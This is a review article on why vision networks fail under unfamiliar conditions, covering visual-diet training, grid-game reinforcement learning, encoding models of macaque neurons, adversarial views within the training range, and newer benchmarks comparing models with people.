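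How HDNet uses an object's surroundings is less clear. It may learn that a chair tends to stand near a table, which would help in any home. However, all the domains show the same 1,288 rooms with the same furniture in the same places. Unless the training and test images come from different rooms, a network that is given the whole image could recognize the room and rely on memorized object locations. A test on rooms kept out of training would distinguish these two explanations.

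### From rendered rooms to photographs

The hardest test used real photographs from ScanNet, though the networks had trained only on rendered images, without pretraining on ImageNet. HDNet scored 0.69 on 350 clear photographs. The best rival scored 0.51 using invariant risk minimization, a method for finding features that work equally well in every training domain. On 700 photographs that included blur and clutter, HDNet scored 0.61 and the best rival 0.53, so the lead shrank from 18 points to 8. The photographs come from the same collection of rooms that the researchers reconstructed for training, so the question about familiar rooms applies here too.

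The 2022 version also tested people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed one word for the object. They scored between 0.65 and 0.67 on all three types of change and 0.66 on photographs. Unlike the networks, people did about equally well on all three types, which fits the idea that their wider experience had prepared them for each one. Their scores are hard to compare with HDNet's because people could type any word, while the network chose among 13 categories.

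Later work imitates how human vision develops. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on videos that began gray and blurred and gradually became colorful and sharp, as an infant's vision does. The models learned without labels, which is closer to how a child learns than HDNet's training was. According to the conference abstract, using this diet before standard training improved object recognition both in-distribution and OOD. One of the paper's two corresponding authors, Mengmi Zhang, also co-authored the visual diet study. An independent group, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that a developmental diet makes models more robust and more reliant on shape.

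### When simpler training works better

All these results favor training data that cover the conditions of later use. Kreiman's work with Madan on game-playing agents includes an exception, which *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compares to practicing tennis indoors for a match in the wind. The text is both a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference and chapter 6 of Madan's thesis.

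They wrote small grid versions of three Atari games, PacMan, Pong and Breakout, and made 60 variations. In each game, a transition function gives the probability of every next state after a given move. The researchers added random noise to these probabilities, so that a ghost might occasionally jump somewhere the rules don't allow. If the game has N states, a transition with probability q and noise δ gets the new probability

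q′ = (Nq + δ) / (N + sum of all the δ values for that move).

In a game with 1,000 states, a δ of 0.5 gives an otherwise impossible jump a probability of roughly 0.05 percent. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the mild setting and 0.5 in the strong one.

The researchers trained and tested the Learnability agent in the noisy game. They trained the Generalization agent in the original game and tested it in the noisy one. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind. The Generalization agent earned more reward in many variations, at both noise levels and with two standard learning algorithms. It also did better in PacMan when the ghosts could teleport during testing but not during its training. In some variations, the Learnability agent did better.

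No agent can beat the best possible strategy for the noisy game, so the Learnability agents that lost must have failed to find it. To see whether exploration explained this, Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action combinations that only one of the two agents had tried during training. This share was larger on average where the Learnability agent won, which suggests that training in the simpler game works when it still leads the agent through the situations it will meet later. They also report correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between this share and the Generalization agent's advantage in reward. Those correlations should be negative if the rest of the analysis is right, so the paper probably has a sign error.

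Another possible reason, which the paper does not test, is the way the agents learn. In Q-learning, one of the two algorithms, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and updates it after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The learning rate α stayed at 0.05, so chance events kept moving the estimates up and down no matter how long the agent trained. Extra noise makes it harder to tell a good move from a slightly worse one, even if the best move is the same in both games.

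This would also explain why the result does not contradict the visual diet study. A network that sees a chair in many materials learns that material is a poor guide to what the object is, whereas an agent learns very little about where to go next from a ghost's random jump. Training under conditions that differ from the test conditions can therefore be harmless, and sometimes helpful, if the difference removes noise but keeps the situations the learner needs to see.

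The evidence comes from three simple games in which most agents stored their estimates in a table. A test with a neural network, only on PacMan, gave consistent results. Bono and colleagues suggest that robots, too, could learn basic skills in simplified settings first. But their agents received the exact position of everything in the game and never had to recognize objects in images.

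## What do the failures mean for the reliability of vision systems?

Neuroscientists use image-recognition networks to model the brain, and these models also have trouble with unfamiliar images. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024), Madan, Xiao and colleagues measured the problem with recordings from macaque monkeys. Kreiman is the last author of the paper, which the team presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

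### Predicting the responses of neurons

The study is about encoding models, which predict how strongly a neuron will respond to an image. To build one, the researchers pass the image i through a network that has already learned to process pictures, such as ResNet-18. They take the activities in one of its late layers as a list of numbers, R(i), and fit a weight for each number:

predicted response = w · R(i) + b.

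Only w and b are fitted to the monkey data, while the network stays fixed. The study therefore tests a linear map from the network's features to neurons, and a failure doesn't mean that the network has stopped recognizing the objects.

Seven monkeys looked at 8,233 different photographs over 109 sessions. Each photograph appeared for 83 milliseconds while implanted electrodes recorded the responses, mostly from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. For the in-distribution test, the researchers held out a random quarter of each session's images. For the out-of-distribution tests, they ranked the images by hue, saturation, intensity, contrast or color temperature and held out the top quarter, the bottom quarter or a band in the middle. In a "high contrast" test, for example, the model learned from the 75 percent of images with the lowest contrast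 and predicted responses to the rest.

The researchers scored each model by the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for how consistently the neurons responded to repeats of the same image. They then divided the OOD score by the in-distribution score, so a ratio of 1 means no accuracy was lost. When they held out the top quarter, the highest ratio was 0.66, for CLIP features on images with high color temperature, and the lowest was 0.2, for a vision transformer on highly saturated images. All eight networks lost accuracy on all five properties.

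According to *Evaluating how brains generalize*, a news report from Harvard's engineering school, the model performed "only about 20 percent as well" on unfamiliar data. That figure is the worst case, and it is a ratio of squared correlations, which fall faster than correlations do. If the correlation were 0.6 on familiar images, a ratio of 0.2 would put it at about 0.27 on unfamiliar ones.

Part of the drop may come from the test images. Correlations tend to be lower when images are more alike, and high-contrast images vary less than a random sample. Training a model on a random sample and testing it on the same high-contrast images would show how much of the drop comes from this lower variation.

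### Distance from the training images

Madan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict how well an encoding model will do on new images. They compare images by the angle between their feature lists. For two lists u and v, the cosine distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For each test image, the researchers find the closest of the N training images, and then average over all n test images:

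D = (1/n) Σ_j min_k d(R(t_j), R(T_k)),

where t_j is a test image and T_k a training image. If a test set has two images, and their closest training images are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, D is 0.2.

To check the measure, D, the researchers picked a random image in each session and sorted the others by their distance from it. They trained the models on images from the nearest 80 percent, discarded the next 10 percent to leave a gap, and split the rest into near and far test sets. Accuracy fell from the in-distribution images to the near set, and again to the far set. D had a rank correlation of −0.49 with accuracy across these tests. The correlation was −0.45 across the 15 tests based on hue, contrast and the other properties, stronger than for two established measures of distribution shift.

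These correlations are moderate, although the researchers call D a strong predictor. Squaring −0.45 gives about 0.2, so D accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how the tests rank. D is still useful because anyone with the images and a pretrained network can compute it before recording from any neurons.

Madan told Harvard SEAS that a model of the brain is not satisfying if it can't generalize, and compared it to laws of motion that work for planets but not for objects falling off a desk. His co-author Will Xiao said that poor generalization limits what neuroscientists can learn from AI models. The Harvard SEAS report does not quote Kreiman. In the paper, all six authors point out that neuroscientists can't simply collect more data, as AI companies do. At the study's pace, showing a monkey a billion pictures once each would take five to seven years without a break.

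The result also matters outside neuroscience, because developers often build vision systems the same way, by fitting a small model to the features of a large pretrained one. The small model failed when its own training data were too narrow, even though the pictures were ordinary photographs of a kind that, as the researchers acknowledge, the pretrained networks had probably been trained on. Retraining the networks on the monkey data might have helped, but the researchers did not try it.

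In *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that resemble the brain more closely are also more robust. They compared the features of 70 networks trained on ImageNet with human brain scans and calculated each network's effective robustness, which is its OOD performance beyond what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. Networks that were more robust to changes in texture also resembled early visual areas more closely. In higher areas, more robust networks showed a closer resemblance only when the people scanned had viewed synthetic images, not natural ones. Recordings made with ordinary photographs, like most of those from the macaques, may therefore be a poor guide to which networks are robust. The evidence is correlational and comes from a conference abstract.

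### Errors inside the training distribution

A vision system can also fail under conditions its training data cover. Madan, Pfister, Boix and colleagues (2021) looked for such failures in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. Kreiman was not a co-author. Chapter 7 of Madan's thesis, "Are these machines even safe inside the distribution?", presents the same work.

An adversarial example is an input that makes a network fail although it differs only slightly from one the network gets right. People usually create one by adding carefully calculated noise to a picture, which makes it differ in some respects from the training data. Madan and his co-authors instead changed only the camera or the lights in a computer-generated scene, and stayed within the range used in training.

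They rendered about half a million training images of objects in 11 categories, choosing the camera and light settings at random from the whole permitted range. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from an image the network classifies correctly. An evolutionary algorithm then tries nearby settings until one produces an error.

| Network | Accuracy on random test images | Correct images with an error nearby, camera changes | Correct images with an error nearby, light changes |
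|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased CNN | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet-18, the camera position changed by an average of only 1.83 percent of its range. The errors were spread over all camera positions, so a developer could not avoid them by ruling out a few difficult angles. People, by contrast, have particular trouble with unusual poses and upside-down objects.

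These networks were not very accurate even on randomly chosen test images. ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of them, so it is less surprising that a search starting from a correctly classified image soon found an error. In the table, the most accurate network also had the fewest errors close to correctly classified images when the camera moved.

But a simpler experiment shows that high accuracy does not make a network reliable. The researchers trained small networks to separate two groups of points, with every coordinate between −10 and 10 in one group and between 20 and 40 in the other. The networks classified more than 99 percent of new points correctly. Yet CMA-Search found an error within the training range near almost every correctly classified point, unless the training set was extremely large.

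Madan and colleagues favor an explanation based on the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. A point counts as central here if each of its coordinates falls in the middle 90 percent of the range. With N coordinates, the share of central points is 0.9^N, which is 90 percent for one coordinate, 12 percent for 20 and less than 0.003 percent for 100. With many coordinates, almost every point is therefore close to the edge of its group in at least one direction. A network that draws the boundary slightly wrong can misclassify very few random points even though nearly all of them have a misclassified point nearby.

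More data helped, but the amount needed grew quickly with the number of coordinates. Going from 20 coordinates to 100 required almost 100 times as many training points, and with 500 coordinates even 10 million points were too few. Adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to a training set of 100,000 points made no difference. When the researchers retrained a robust network from different random starting weights, the search for errors succeeded for 99 percent of points, compared with 22 percent or less when they changed other sources of randomness.

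It is less clear whether the same geometry explains the errors on pictures, because the true boundary between "chair" and "table" in a space of images is hard to locate. Searching for the worst nearby view also exaggerates the danger in ordinary use, where nobody deliberately moves the camera in the most harmful direction. But a camera on a moving car passes through many views, and one of them could cause an error without an attacker. A system that combined several frames might recover from the error, but the study did not test this.

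### What Madan and Kreiman conclude

Madan begins his thesis with the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 without having practiced a water landing. He would rather fly with that pilot than with a highly skilled AI that had equally little practice. He describes self-driving cars that fail when they encounter heavy snow, fog, temporary road markings or jaywalkers. His central claim is that OOD generalization depends on the diversity of the data as well as on dataset size and architecture.

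None of Kreiman's experiments tests a driving system, so the cars illustrate the problem but aren't evidence for the claim about diversity. That evidence comes from the work on viewpoints, lighting and materials. In Chapter 7, the training images evenly covered the whole range of camera and light settings, yet the networks still made errors throughout that range. Diverse data can therefore improve a system's performance in new conditions and still leave it unreliable in familiar ones.

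The 2022 paper on category–viewpoint combinations expresses the hope that the work will help make CNNs trustworthy, and it mentions traffic monitoring and medical imaging. Its experiments used toy vehicles, rendered cars and handwritten digits, so its value for such applications is still a hope.

In *Toward a World with Intelligent Machines That Can Interpret the Visual World*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Kreiman is concerned that ordinary tests overstate how well vision systems work because the test images are too similar to the training images. For example, tourists photograph the Leaning Tower of Pisa from a few spots, usually in good weather. A network could do very well on held-out tourist photographs but fail on a picture taken by a drone in the rain. In one collection of videos, a program can guess "breaststroke" from the number of blue pixels without understanding swimming. Kreiman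 suggests that when such a crude method beats chance, the test is probably too easy.

Kreiman thinks the importance of these failures depends on how a system is used. A social network that labels holiday pictures can miss the drone photograph without much harm, but a self-driving car must detect a cow crossing the highway, however rare that is. He distinguishes interpolation within a distribution from extrapolation beyond it, and adds that "precisely what is meant by distribution is not well defined." His studies with Madan deal with this by defining the distribution through a list of camera angles, materials or contrast levels, but nobody has such a list for the scenes a car will encounter on the road.

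Kreiman also doubts that people are a fair standard. He imagines someone who has only ever seen still pictures of ants and snakes, and asks whether that person would recognize a bird as an animal. People who find a network's failure on this task ridiculous forget how much they have seen. He writes that radiologists who learned from mammograms of white women in their fifties may do worse with other patients, just as an algorithm might. Madan probably has this kind of argument in mind when he reports that his advisor questions whether humans truly generalize. The thought experiment can't answer that question, since no such person exists to test.

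In the visual diet paper, Kreiman, Madan and their co-authors similarly call generalization "ill-defined" because it depends on the training and test distributions. They note that people also struggle when the statistics of images change, such as when they try to read bar codes or learn to interpret medical scans. They suggest that giving machines a visual diet like ours could speed up alignment, meaning agreement between human and machine vision. For example, a change too small for people to notice should not alter a machine's answer.

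In the 2021 chapter, Kreiman expected machines to match human vision eventually and saw no physical limit that would stop them, although he thought they were still far from answering any question about any picture. According to CBMM's summary of his recorded lecture *Deciphering brain codes to build smarter AI*, he names context, action recognition and image captioning as remaining challenges.

### Current models compared with people

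Models have improved a lot since most of these studies. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 people on heavily distorted photographs. Older robustness tests add blur or noise, which is now familiar to models trained on huge collections of web images. A good score on such a test may only mean that the model has seen blurred pictures before. Kreiman makes the same complaint about the Tower of Pisa.

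The researchers therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the task is to sort the images into 16 categories. On three distortions (mosaics, digital glitches and bent vertical lines), the best models and the best people performed about equally well. On the other three, which involve stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark, the best model was far ahead.

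The comparison uses the best model and the best person for each distortion, so it doesn't show that any one model beats people on every distortion. One large transformer, for example, scored 99.8 percent on clean images but 24.6 percent on those with stickers. After training on the same kinds of distortion, it reached 67.4 percent, which again shows the value of training data that cover the test conditions. The study also included the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old.

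LAION-C weakens the general claim that people cope with the unexpected and machines don't. It provides little evidence about viewpoints, because its distortions alter a flat picture without changing the camera's position.

Li and colleagues also found that models and people tend to make different mistakes. They used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If each is right on 80 percent of images, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a c_obs of 0.78 would give a κ of about 0.31. In the study, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 1 would mean errors on exactly the same images. In a CBMM lecture, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) likewise describes how the most advanced networks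 fail in ways quite unlike humans, and calls for new data diets among other changes.

Because of this difference, a person who checks a model's answers can catch errors the model makes. But people who judge a system by what they themselves find easy will be poor at predicting where it will fail, even if its accuracy equals a human's.

### Predicting failures before use

Developers want to know in advance which of two networks will perform better under new conditions. The distance measure from the macaque study requires a sample of the new images. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs using only a network's responses to familiar images.

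They treat the feature lists of all images in one category as a cloud of points. Two properties of the clouds turned out to be informative. The effective dimension, D_eff, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies in ways that matter for telling categories apart. The utility, Ψ_eff, is low when the network has squeezed the clouds more than it needed to. Both enter a formula for the number of features needed to separate P categories:

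N_crit = P · D_eff / [Ψ_eff (1 + 1/R_eff²)],

where R_eff is the effective radius of the clouds. A low dimension makes the training categories easier to separate, so training tends to reward it. But in networks with similar in-distribution accuracy, a low dimension and low utility went with worse results on new categories. The researchers suspect that such networks rely on too few features.

They tried this on 20 network designs that the PyTorch software library offers in two trained versions, the second always more accurate on ImageNet. For each version, they kept the features fixed and trained a new final layer on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars and aircraft. The rule of choosing the version with the higher dimension and utility picked the better one in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of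 the time, worse than chance. The rule did poorly on two large vision transformers, with 5 correct choices out of 18.

The result does not hold for every kind of change. When Chou and colleagues kept the categories the same but added noise to the images or changed their brightness, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. They did not test new viewpoints, which also leave the category unchanged.

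This may explain an apparent conflict with the 2022 paper, where networks with more invariant units did better on unseen combinations. A unit that ignores viewpoint removes variation within a category, which shrinks the clouds. That helps the network recognize a familiar car from a new angle, but it could hurt when the network has to learn a new category that depends on the discarded details. If so, no single internal measure will identify a reliable network, and a developer has to decide first which changes the system must withstand.
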